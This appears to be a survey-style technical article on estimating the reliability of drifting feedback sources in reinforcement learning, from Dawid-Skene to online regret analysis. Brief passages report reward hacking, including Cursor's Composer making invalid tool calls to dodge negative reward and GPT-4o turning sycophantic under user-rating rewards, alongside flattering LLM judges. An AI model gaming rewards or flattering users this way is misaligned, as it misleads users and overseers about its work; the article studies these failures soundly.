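# Learning which feedback sources to trust while their reliability changes

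## Feedback sources, reliability and regret

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In language model training, the scores come from people, other models and automatic tests, all of which make mistakes, so the usual textbook assumption that the score is correct seldom holds. A system that learns from several of these sources must determine how much to trust each one while it is still learning. Statisticians have studied a related problem since 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated annotators' error rates from a finished dataset. In the online problem, cases arrive one at a time, the learner must act on each, and a source that was accurate last month, or on the last topic, may be inaccurate now.

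A source is anything that scores, labels or compares the learner's outputs, whether a person, a language-model judge, a reward model or a test. Its reliability is how closely its reports match the true value. The learner multiplies each source's reports by a number, called the source's trust weight, when combining them with reports from other sources. Matching these weights to the sources' reliabilities is difficult because nobody observes the reliabilities directly.

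### What current systems learn from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare answers, and developers usually fit a reward model, a network that predicts those ratings, to use in place of the people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on a check that a program can run, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematical problem. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so developers have turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a language-model judge applies to each answer. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend the reward beyond verifiable domains but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

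Developers mix these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes using rule-based verifiers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a rubric-guided judge for the rest. The model being trained is also the judge, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) merges rubric-based, global and code-based scores into one reward.

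How much weight each feedback source gets matters as much as which sources are used. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users and validate what they already thought. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

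Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, offers a still closer match to the online problem. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company serves a version of its Composer model to users, turns their responses into rewards, and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours.

### Why the sources disagree

Some disagreement is simply error. Human annotators misjudge outputs because of knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases (*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*), and reward models that learn from them often put too much weight on length or agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness. Language-model judges are biased too, and the problem persists in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for bias, including position and sentiment bias,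 and found that the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

LLM judges and human experts also rank faults differently. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI agent correctly flagged a term-and-renewal sentence that amounted to a three-year commercial lock-in. The judge failed the agent's work for not flagging a stray punctuation mark, but a human expert rejected the verdict.

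Other disagreements are harder to call errors. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a model before and after training on rubric rewards. On science questions, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred them in 262 of 300 pairs, favoring completeness despite the added length. Another, GPT-5.6-luna, did not. Which judge is reliable depends on what the developer wants from an answer. The theory assumes that someone has already decided this and that a true reward exists, even if no one can observe it.

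### A running example and a protocol

Suppose that five sources score an assistant's answers between 0 and 1. Two are human raters, whose scores are noisy but right on average. The third is a reward model that tracks quality fairly well but scores longer answers slightly higher. The fourth is a test that recomputes the answer to any arithmetic problem and returns no score otherwise. The fifth is a language-model judge that is accurate on arithmetic but, on contested topics, gives a high score to any answer that agrees with the user. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) describes a similar evaluator, accurate on arithmetic but biased towards the user's prior opinion on politics.

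A learner with a single trust weight per source will handle this judge badly. On arithmetic, the judge agrees with the test nearly every time, so the learner gives it a high weight. The learner then uses the same weight on politics, where the test can't check the judge.

The interaction runs in rounds:

1. A case arrives, with observable features such as its topic. These features are its context.
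2. The learner acts. The assistant, for instance, picks an answer.
3. Sources report on that action. Under full feedback every source reports; under partial feedback only the sources that the learner queries do.
4. An audit may follow, in which the learner observes the trusted answer and can score the sources against it. Audits are usually rare or costly.
5. The learner updates its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and its trust weights.

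In Ghasemi and Crowley's version, each round has a fixed probability of an audit. Every round changes the policy, but only audited rounds change the trust weights. A familiar way for platforms to audit human raters is the golden question, an item with a known answer, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes.

A missing report in step 3 can mislead as much as a wrong one. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

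### True reward, bias and noise

The report of source $m$ in round $t$ has three parts:

$$y_{t,m} = R^*(x_t,a_t) + b_{t,m}(x_t,a_t) + \varepsilon_{t,m}$$

Here $x_t$ is the context, $a_t$ the action and $R^*$ the true reward. The bias $b_{t,m}$ is the source's average error relative to the true reward for that kind of context and action, and the noise $\varepsilon_{t,m}$ is random error with a mean of zero. The bias has a time index so that it can drift, whereas Ghasemi and Crowley use the same decomposition with a bias that does not depend on $t$.

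Suppose a user is mistaken about a political question. An answer that corrects the user is worth 0.8, and one that agrees is worth 0.3. If the judge gives the correction 0.4 and the agreement 0.9, its bias is −0.4 on the correction and +0.6 on the agreement.

The plain average of $M$ reports equals the true reward plus the average bias and the average noise. If the sources' noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average noise has variance $\sigma^2/M$. For sources whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the average noise is about 0.09 with five sources and about 0.045 with twenty. Bias does not shrink in this way. On the political question four sources report, since the test returns nothing. Without noise and the reward model's bonus for length, the average still favours the correction by 0.25 if the three sources other than the judge track the true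 reward. If two of those three share the judge's leaning, the average favours agreement by 0.25, and adding more sources in the same proportions only reduces the noise around that value. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that this cannot be detected from the reports alone. With trust weights that sum to one, the bias of the combined report is $\sum_m w_m b_{t,m}$ instead of the plain average of the biases, which helps if the weight moves away from sources that are biased on the case at hand.

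Across many cases, shared bias appears as correlated error, and this is measurable. If $k$ equally noisy sources have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language-model judges from seven model families, which classified how pairs of sentences relate. On one dataset the correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. As $k$ grows the formula levels off at $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join the panel. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli took the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the truth, so some of these mistakes may be items on which people themselves divide, but differences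 in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on that dataset. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a bank of ten judges, which were worth roughly 3.5.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that the training of language models is robust to erroneous rewards. The equation gives a reason to expect this for errors that behave like noise, since they tend to cancel over many updates, but not for errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

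### Observed and latent, static and dynamic regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with some better course of action. Its definition depends on how reward is measured and on the benchmark. Observed regret uses the reward that the sources report, while latent regret uses the true reward, which the learner does not see. Static regret compares the learner with the single best action or source over the whole run, while dynamic regret compares it with the best action or source at each moment. Either measure of reward can be combined with either benchmark, so a theorem about "regret" may concern any of four quantities.

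Suppose the judge has all the trust weight after doing well on arithmetic. In each round, the assistant either corrects the user or agrees. The table omits noise and gives values for both answers, although the learner receives a report only on the answer it chose. Losses are measured against the better answer in that round.

| Round | Case | True reward (correct / agree) | Judge's report (correct / agree) | Choice | Observed loss | Latent loss |
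|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic, user wrong | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Arithmetic, user right | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | Agree | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Politics, user wrong | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Agree | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Politics, user right | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Agree | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Politics, user wrong | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Agree | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Politics, user wrong | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 | Agree | 0 | 0.5 |
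| Total | | | | | 0 | 1.5 |

Dynamic observed regret is zero, and dynamic latent regret is 1.5. The assistant earned 3.5 in true reward. Correcting the user every time would have earned 3.7 and agreeing every time 2.7, so static latent regret is only 0.2, even though the assistant chose the worse answer in half of the rounds. Static observed regret is −0.8 because the judge's reports on the assistant's choices sum to 5.4, while agreeing every time, the best fixed action by the judge's scores, would have totaled 4.6.

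Even within static regret, the choice of benchmark can hide much of the loss. A human rater whose noise never reversed the order of two answers would have led the assistant to the better one in every round, so latent regret against the best single source is again 1.5. In contextual bandit problems, a learner sees a context, picks one action and learns only that action's reward. Papers on these problems often use the best fixed rule from contexts to actions as the benchmark, which can pick different actions in different contexts but does not change over time.

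Low regret on the reported rewards (observed regret) can guarantee high regret on the true rewards (latent regret). Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed set of actions in which the action that the reports favour is truly worse than the best one by $\Delta$. If a learner's observed regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, it can choose the other actions only in a vanishing share of rounds, since each such choice adds to its observed regret. A more efficient learner settles on the favoured action sooner, but every such learner ends up picking it almost always and loses close to $\Delta T$ in true reward.

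The GPT-4o episode resembles this, though no one had a true reward to measure it against. Offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it three days later. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar split in an experiment, where judges that applied the rubric preferred the trained model and judges without it preferred the model from before training. The judges without the rubric are also just a feedback source, so the experiment shows a gap between sources but only suggests a latent loss.

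### Three ways in which reliability varies

Reliability is context-dependent when the bias $b_{t,m}(x,a)$ differs between kinds of case but stays fixed for each kind. For example, once the learner finds that the flattering judge is biased on politics, that finding stays true, so old audits remain useful.

Drift is a change over time in a source's reliability on the same kind of case, and it makes old audits out of date. A rater may tire, or a developer may replace the model behind a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often judges reverse a verdict when two answers swap positions. The rate was 32% for the small Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7% and 14.7% for releases of MiniMax, so a change of release within one family can move the error rate by a few percentage points. In the design *DeepSeek-V4* describes, the judge is part of the network being trained,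 so any update may make it more or less reliable.

A source can also seem to drift while its bias function stays the same. As the policy changes, the assistant may produce more answers of the kind that the source scores wrongly, which lowers the source's average accuracy. A learner that responds by discarding its old audits loses information that is still valid. The literature does not always distinguish this apparent drift from a real change in the bias function. In their paper on objective decoupling, Ghasemi and Crowley write that an evaluator's reliability may drift, "becoming lazy or sycophantic in specific regions", which combines change over time with differences between contexts. Their analysis of contextual trust assumes a fixed boundary between a source's reliable and unreliable contexts, and they list moving boundaries among its limitations.

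A source's reliability may also change in response to being judged, in which case its bias depends on the learner's own audits and weights. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model human labellers who misreport to pull the aggregate towards their own preferences, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is motivated by the same concern. Ghasemi and Crowley simulate biased sources that reduce their bias when their trust weight falls, to regain influence. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, found that language-model judges become more lenient when their instructions mention consequences for the model under evaluation, though the judge's own trust weight was not at stake in that experiment. Audits are less effective against sources that respond to them. Annotators can defeat golden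 questions by colluding, and a rater who recognises the audited items can be accurate on those and careless on everything else.

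## Estimating annotators from a finished dataset, and what changes online

Patient records often contain conflicting answers to the same question, and usually nobody knows which is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such records using only the pattern of agreement and disagreement. Their method works on the whole dataset at once. Much of the later work on combining crowdsourced labels builds on it, and its assumptions explain many of the problems that arise when a learner has to act while labels are still coming in.

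### The model and its two steps

Suppose $M$ sources label $N$ items, and each item $i$ belongs to one of $K$ classes, but the true class is unknown. Each source $m$ has an error matrix $C_m$, whose entry $C_m(l,c)$ is the probability that the source reports class $c$ when the true class is $l$. A perfect source's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix can represent error rates that differ between classes, such as those of a lenient rater who passes nearly every good answer and half of the bad ones. Much of the theory uses the simpler one-coin model, in which a source is right with the same probability whatever the true class.

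With the true classes in hand, estimating an error matrix would be a matter of counting. With the error matrices in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each class for each item. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they used expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

1. The expectation step holds the error matrices fixed and computes the probability $q_{il}$ that item $i$ belongs to class $l$. Here $y_{im}$ is the label that source $m$ gave and $\pi_l$ is the share of items in class $l$.

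$$q_{il} = \frac{\pi_l \prod_m C_m(l,y_{im})}{\sum_{l'} \pi_{l'} \prod_m C_m(l',y_{im})}$$

2. The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and recomputes each error matrix by counting, with each item counted towards class $l$ in proportion to $q_{il}$.

$$C_m(l,c) = \frac{\sum_i q_{il}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{im}=c]}{\sum_i q_{il}}$$

The product runs over the sources that labelled item $i$, and the sums run over the items that source $m$ labelled. A round of the two steps never lowers the likelihood of the observed labels, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum.

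### Three raters

Raters A, B and C answer yes-or-no questions. A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. On one item, A votes yes, and B and C vote no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, A's vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the votes of B and C each divide them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds of yes are therefore 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so yes has probability 0.80, although the majority voted no.

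Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a weighted vote, in which a source with accuracy $p$ has trust weight $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A has weight 2.20, and B and C have 0.41 each. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, prove that no other rule makes fewer errors when the accuracies are known and the sources err independently.

EM must first estimate the accuracies. The table shows its progress from a majority-vote start, assuming the one-coin model and unlimited items.

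| Round | Estimated accuracy of A | Estimated accuracy of B and C | Probability of yes when only A votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first round overestimates the accuracy of B and C because each of them helps to form the majority that they are scored against. EM, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", needs six rounds to choose A's answer on the disputed item and several hundred more to come close to the true accuracies.

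There is a shorter route. Two sources with accuracies $p$ and $p'$ agree on a share $\frac12 + 2(p-\frac12)(p'-\frac12)$ of yes-or-no items. A therefore agrees with B on 58% of items and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Three agreement rates determine three accuracies:

$$\left(p_A - \tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac{0.08 \times 0.08}{2 \times 0.02} = 0.16$$

This gives A an accuracy of 0.9 without any known answers. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016), by the two researchers who developed the streaming algorithm, reports that the best possible error rate for binary labels can be reached without EM.

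The calculation depends on a very small signal, though. B and C agree only two percentage points more often than they would by guessing at random, and with 1,000 items the sampling error in that difference is about 1.6 points.

### What the model assumes

EM assumes that the sources err independently given the true class. Kohli measured nine language-model judges that together carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Such judges violate the assumption badly, and EM will count their shared mistakes as evidence that they are right. The next section covers how a biased majority defeats consensus altogether. Errors can also be correlated because some items are easier than others. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010), which uses radiologists' readings of medical images, acknowledges that independence does not hold in general, since almost every radiologist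 recognises an advanced cancer.

The method must also assume that the sources are better than chance on the whole. If every accuracy $p$ became $1-p$ and every true answer flipped, the labels would look the same, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. Individual sources may still be worse than chance, because a source that is reliably wrong is informative once the method has learned to invert its answers.

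Bonald and Combes require slightly more than a mostly truthful crowd. The average error rate must be below $\frac12-\frac1M$. They illustrate why with a crowd in which one source is perfect and the rest guess at random. No two sources agree more often than chance, so the labels can't be used to identify the perfect one.

Finally, each source's error matrix must stay the same across the dataset. Suppose A's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% halfway through. A pooled estimate puts A at 70%, so the odds on the disputed item are (0.7/0.3)/2.25 = 1.04 throughout, and the probability of yes is about 0.51. The correct probability is 0.80 before the change and 0.31 after it.

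A test of fit that ignores the order of the items cannot detect this mistake, because B and C do not change and the labels have exactly the distribution that a steady 70% rater would have produced. At 70%, A's weight is 0.85, just above the combined 0.81 of B and C, so the pooled method follows A on every item. It is right on 90% of items in the first half and 50% in the second, or 70% overall. Separate weights for the two halves would have given 75%, and a plain majority vote 69.6%, so in this example a single fall in one source's accuracy removes nearly all of the benefit of estimating accuracies.

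### Known guarantees

For more than thirty years the method had no accuracy guarantee. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, asked how many labels one must buy to reach a target error rate. They replaced EM with belief propagation, which passes messages between items and workers about their likely labels and reliabilities, and proved that the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum. The analysis assigns items to workers using a random regular graph, which constrains the numbers of workers and items. This assignment is fixed in advance, and they conclude that adaptive designs will reach their full value only with a reliable worker reputation system.

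Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, gave a guarantee for EM itself in the one-coin model. They modified it to keep estimated accuracies away from 0 and 1, where EM gets stuck, and supplied a better starting point. With high probability, the average label error is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12 M\bar\nu\right), \qquad \bar\nu = \frac1M\sum_m (2p_m-1)^2$$

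and the exponent is larger still when the sources are uniformly good. The quantity $\bar\nu$ behaves roughly like the share of experts in the crowd. Gao and Zhou also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on the exponent by more than a constant factor. Every estimated accuracy lies within $2\sqrt{\log N/N}$ of the truth, or about six percentage points for 10,000 items.

The conditions are demanding. The starting point cannot be computed if yes and no are equally common. For a hundred raters of whom thirty are perfect and the rest guess, the bound is $e^{-15}$, but the stated conditions require nearly three million items. The method can still, in principle, do better than majority voting. If 10,000 raters include only 100 perfect ones and the others guess, the majority is wrong on about 16% of items, because the guessers' wrong votes exceed their correct ones by enough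 to outweigh the experts.

*Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) handles more than two classes and estimates a full error matrix for each source. It divides the sources into three groups, estimates each group's average error matrix from how the groups' labels vary together, and uses these averages to recover the individual matrices, which become the starting point for EM. After one round of EM, every label is correct with high probability if the number of sources exceeds roughly $1/\bar D$, up to logarithmic factors, and the dataset is large enough. Here $\bar D$ measures how well the average source separates the two classes that are hardest to tell apart. With fewer than $1/(4\bar D)$ sources, any method will get a constant fraction of labels wrong in the worst case. If all the raters are like B, $1/\bar D$ is about twelve.

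The required number of items, however, grows with the fifth power of the number of classes and the inverse thirteenth power of a quantity that shrinks when the groups' labels separate the classes poorly. Zhang and colleagues note that these constants may be improvable. They also tested the methods on real data with known answers and got the following percentages of wrong labels.

| Dataset | Items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene from majority vote | Dawid-Skene from group estimates | Karger and colleagues |
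|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 24.07 | 11.11 | 10.09 | 11.11 |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 10.31 | 7.12 | 7.12 | 39.75 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 34.86 | 30.02 | 29.80 | 51.96 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 19.58 | 16.66 | 16.89 | 31.72 |
| Web search relevance | 2,665 | 26.93 | 15.74 | 15.86 | 42.93 |

Dawid-Skene beats majority voting on all five datasets, by roughly three to fourteen points, and the starting point that made the proof possible makes little difference to the result. Belief propagation also has a theoretical guarantee, but it does worse than majority voting on four of the five datasets, presumably because real data do not meet its idealised assumptions, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Proving that a method is optimal under its model is therefore weak evidence that it will perform well on data that do not fit the model.

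### When accuracy depends on the item

Gao and Zhou describe a case in which Dawid-Skene does worse than counting votes. Half of the raters are 80% accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. With one accuracy per rater, the method learns mostly from the common items. It therefore gives most of the weight to the raters who are good at those, even on the rare items, where they are guessing.

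If $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ items are rare, the overall error rate is at least $\frac18 N^{-1/2}$ with probability 0.3 or more, however many raters there are. With 10,000 items, 100 are rare, and this error rate means a dozen or more wrong labels. Majority voting's error rate, by contrast, falls exponentially with the number of raters. The judge from the running example, which is accurate on arithmetic but flattering on politics, creates the same problem whenever most of the log is arithmetic.

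Raykar and colleagues use each item's features only to help predict its true label. They train a classifier together with two accuracies for each annotator: sensitivity (the chance of labelling a true positive as positive) and specificity (the chance of labelling a true negative as negative). The log-odds that the true label is positive are then the classifier's score plus a vote in which each annotator's weight is the sum of the log-odds of their two accuracies. Raykar and colleagues assume that neither accuracy depends on the item, which they call reasonable but not entirely true, as some radiologists are known to be good at detecting particular kinds of lesion.

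Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, drop the assumption. Annotator $m$ labels an item with features $x$ correctly with probability

$$\eta_m(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w_m^\top x-\gamma_m)}$$

where $w_m$ records how each feature raises or lowers that annotator's accuracy and $\gamma_m$ sets the general level. The method estimates both along with a classifier for the true label. A radiologist who struggles with blurred images would have a negative coefficient on blur. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, replace the logistic function with a neural network and extend the idea to more than two classes. Their model has so many parameters that they first train it on labels from a simpler method, such as majority voting or Dawid-Skene, and errors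 in those labels can carry over.

More detailed models need more data per source, and that data is often scarce. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared six models on four datasets in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. Models that describe individual annotators generally did better, but those that estimate each annotator in isolation can overfit. In one dataset with four classes, the median annotator labelled 13 items, while an annotator's error matrix has 12 free entries. A hierarchical version of Dawid-Skene addresses this by pulling each annotator's estimate towards the population average, more strongly when that annotator has labelled few items. An online learner has the same shortage of data each time a new source arrives.

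In all of these models, an annotator's reliability depends on the kind of item but does not change over time. Adding the date to the features would let accuracy rise or fall over the dataset, but those changes could be estimated only in retrospect.

### What changes online

An online learner can use only the data it has already seen. When the disputed item arrives in round 1, the learner has no evidence that A is more accurate than B or C. If it assumes 70% accuracy for all three, it gives yes a probability of 0.30 and answers no. The evidence that A was the better rater comes only after the learner has answered.

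This handicap can be small when reliability never changes. Bonald and Combes keep a running average of how often each source agrees with the others, convert the averages into error rates, and use the weights from tasks 1 to $t$ to label task $t+1$. They prove that the regret, which is the expected number of labels that differ from those of an oracle that knows the exact error rates, stays finite however many tasks arrive. This is because the chance that the estimates are off by a given amount falls exponentially with $t$.

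However, the three raters don't meet the condition on the average error rate. With $M=3$, the average must be below one in six, and theirs is 30%. The setting is also easier than the protocol in the previous section, because the algorithm's labels don't affect later tasks or reports.

In most online problems, the learner's choices determine which data exist, so a learner that stops asking annotator A will not find out whether A's reliability has recovered. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) makes this dependence explicit by defining the dataset at time $t$ as the result of a sequence of decisions about which annotator answers which query.

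Selective querying can also distort the estimates. Suppose the learner saves money by asking C only when A and B disagree. On yes-or-no questions, C then agrees with exactly one of them, so C's agreement rate, averaged over A and B, is 50% whether C is an expert or guesses at random. Bonald and Combes avoid this by assuming that each source answers with a fixed probability. EM can handle selective querying if the decision to ask depends only on labels it has on record, but no method can recover reports on actions the learner never took.

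Mistakes also reduce reward as soon as the online learner makes them. Someone cleaning a dataset can spend a week improving a poor set of labels and deliver only the final version. The online learner can't recover the reward lost to early errors, even if its estimates later become perfect, and it loses more in any round in which it tries a doubtful source or action to gain information. It therefore has to weigh the value of that information against the lost reward, a tradeoff that doesn't arise once the labels have been bought.

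Bad feedback continues to affect the policy after the learner has trained on it. In Dawid-Skene, a wrong label estimate is an entry in a table that the next expectation step can overwrite. Once an assistant has trained on the flattering judge's scores, their effect is spread across its parameters, and lowering the judge's trust weight only limits further damage. Reverting to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, discards good updates along with bad ones. Retraining from the log with corrected weights is more precise, but the log contains feedback on answers from a policy that the bad scores had already distorted. Streaming methods that save memory by not storing labels make this retraining impossible.

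A source's reliability can change while the learner is relying on it. Suppose that A's accuracy drops to 50% after round 1,000 and the learner keeps a running average of it. In a later round $t$ the average is $0.5+400/t$. A outvotes B and C until its estimated accuracy falls below about 69%, which happens around round 2,080. For about 1,080 rounds, the learner follows A and is right half the time, when B and C together would have been right 60% of the time, so it makes about 108 extra errors. Compared with the pooled offline estimate, the running average does well before the change and badly for a long time afterwards, and the delay grows with the length of A's good record. Filters that discount old evidence shorten the delay but have a drawback, which is covered in the discussion of moving reliability.

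Dawid-Skene is also designed to estimate labels and error matrices accurately, while the online learner is designed to keep regret low, so an estimate matters only if it changes a decision. In the first half of the finished dataset, the pooled method gave yes a probability of 0.51 when the right figure was 0.80. That estimate is poor, but it leads to the same decision because both figures favour yes. Conversely, in Gao and Zhou's example, only a dozen labels in 10,000 are wrong, but all of the avoidable errors fall on one kind of item. If the stakes for that kind are high, regret can be large even though average label accuracy is above 99%.

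### Cases in between

Some procedures fall between estimating from a finished dataset and estimating online. They should be treated as online if an estimate affects rewards or later data before anyone can revise it.

Refitting Dawid-Skene each day on a sliding window of the latest items is repeated offline estimation if the output is a set of labels for use next month. The problem is online if the learner uses the fitted weights to choose the next day's answers, in which case the window is how it discards older data.

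The window length is hard to choose because a window short enough to react to the fall in A's accuracy may be too short to estimate anyone's. Over 1,000 items, the agreement between B and C is barely distinguishable from chance. A window that lies wholly after the fall has a worse problem. Because A is guessing, the only informative figure is that B and C agree on 52% of items, which fits accuracies of 60% and 60%, 70% and 55%, or 90% and 52.5%. Further data from these three raters cannot settle which pair is right, but older items or an audit would.

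Online EM departs further from the original. For each new item, it runs the expectation step once with the current error matrices and adds the resulting probabilities to running counts. It never returns to old items, so an early misjudgement of A remains in the counts until newer evidence outweighs it. Giving the $t$-th item weight $1/t$ is appropriate only if reliability is fixed. A constant weight gradually discounts old items, so the estimates can follow drift but never fully settle.

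Bonald and Combes knew of only one earlier streaming algorithm for this problem, a recursive form of EM, and knew of no performance guarantee for it. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) presents an online method with theoretical guarantees for binary labels, and calls it the only viable alternative to majority voting for real-time decisions. A guarantee about labels does not necessarily carry over to regret when the sources respond to the learner. Hao and Duan show that EM's regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds in that setting.

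Preference training in weekly batches combines the offline and online problems. Within a week, the policy is fixed and the comparisons form a finished dataset, so Friday's labels can correct the estimate of a rater who worked on Monday. Between weeks, the problem is online because the trained policy produces the answers that raters compare next. Each batch counts as one round, so a weekly schedule has 52 rounds a year, while a five-hour cycle, like the fastest at Cursor, has about 1,750. A shorter cycle lets the developer respond sooner, but it also lets errors reach the policy sooner and leaves fewer labels per batch to catch them. If a rater's reliability changes mid-week, that week's estimate mixes the reliability before and after the change, as the pooled 70% estimate does on a larger scale.

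Offline estimation is better when a decision can wait. It uses every label to judge every source, so it gives the disputed item from round 1 a 0.80 probability of yes, whereas the online learner answered no. It can restart EM from several initial guesses and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. It can also compare models on held-out labels, as Paun and colleagues did by hiding a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time and measuring how well each model predicted them.

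A finished dataset also makes drift easier to handle. The pooled estimate of 0.51 came from assuming fixed reliability. A model that lets A's accuracy change once can use the items before and after the change to locate it. The model can estimate B's and C's accuracies from the whole dataset, including the first half, where A's agreement with each of them makes those accuracies identifiable. With enough items, it will recover both of A's accuracies, 0.80 and 0.31. An online learner that keeps its log can run the same analysis overnight. The corrected labels come too late to recover the rewards it has already lost, but it can use them to set the next day's trust weights and to train the next version of the policy on cleaner data.

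## What a source can be checked against

Dawid and Skene's method scores every source against the others, which works only if the sources are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. A learner that can't assume this needs other evidence that a source is unreliable, which can come from later outcomes, from audits or fixed rules known to be true, or from signals in its own training. The reward that the sources report is not evidence of their reliability, even when the learner earns a lot of it.

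### Why a good score proves nothing

As Ghasemi and Crowley showed in their paper on objective decoupling, a learner with low observed regret settles on the action that the reports favour, even if that action is truly worse than the best one by $\Delta$. Their proof also shows how fast the loss builds up. Suppose that the average report favours the action over every other by at least $\delta$. A standard bandit algorithm keeps its observed regret below $C\sqrt{T\ln T}$ over $T$ rounds, for some constant $C$, so it can spend at most $C\sqrt{T\ln T}/\delta$ rounds on other actions:

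$$\text{latent regret} \;\ge\; \Delta\left(T-\frac{C\sqrt{T\ln T}}{\delta}\right)$$

When a user is wrong about politics, the flattering judge from the running example prefers agreement by 0.5, although agreeing is actually 0.5 worse than correcting the user. With $C=1$ and 10,000 of these rounds, the learner corrects the user at most 607 times and loses an average of at least 0.47 per round. Over a million rounds, the average loss is almost 0.50. A learner that chose between agreeing and correcting by coin toss would lose 0.25 per round on average.

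The bound takes effect slowly when the reports favour the wrong action by a small margin. If $\delta$ were 0.01, it would give no information about the first 10,000 rounds. It also assumes that the set of actions and the action the reports favour stay fixed. Within those limits, a learner's observed regret would be just as low if the judge were truthful, so the learner needs other evidence to tell whether the judge is truthful.

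### Agreement with other sources

When several sources score the same case, each can be partly checked against the others without collecting more data. This check assumes that the truth lies where most of the reports converge. That assumption can fail when sources share errors, as when all nine of Kohli's language-model judges were wrong on the same 51 items. It can also fail when biased raters form a coalition. In simulations by Ghasemi and Crowley, the Dawid-Skene method did well when 20% of the sources were biased but performed very poorly at 60%.

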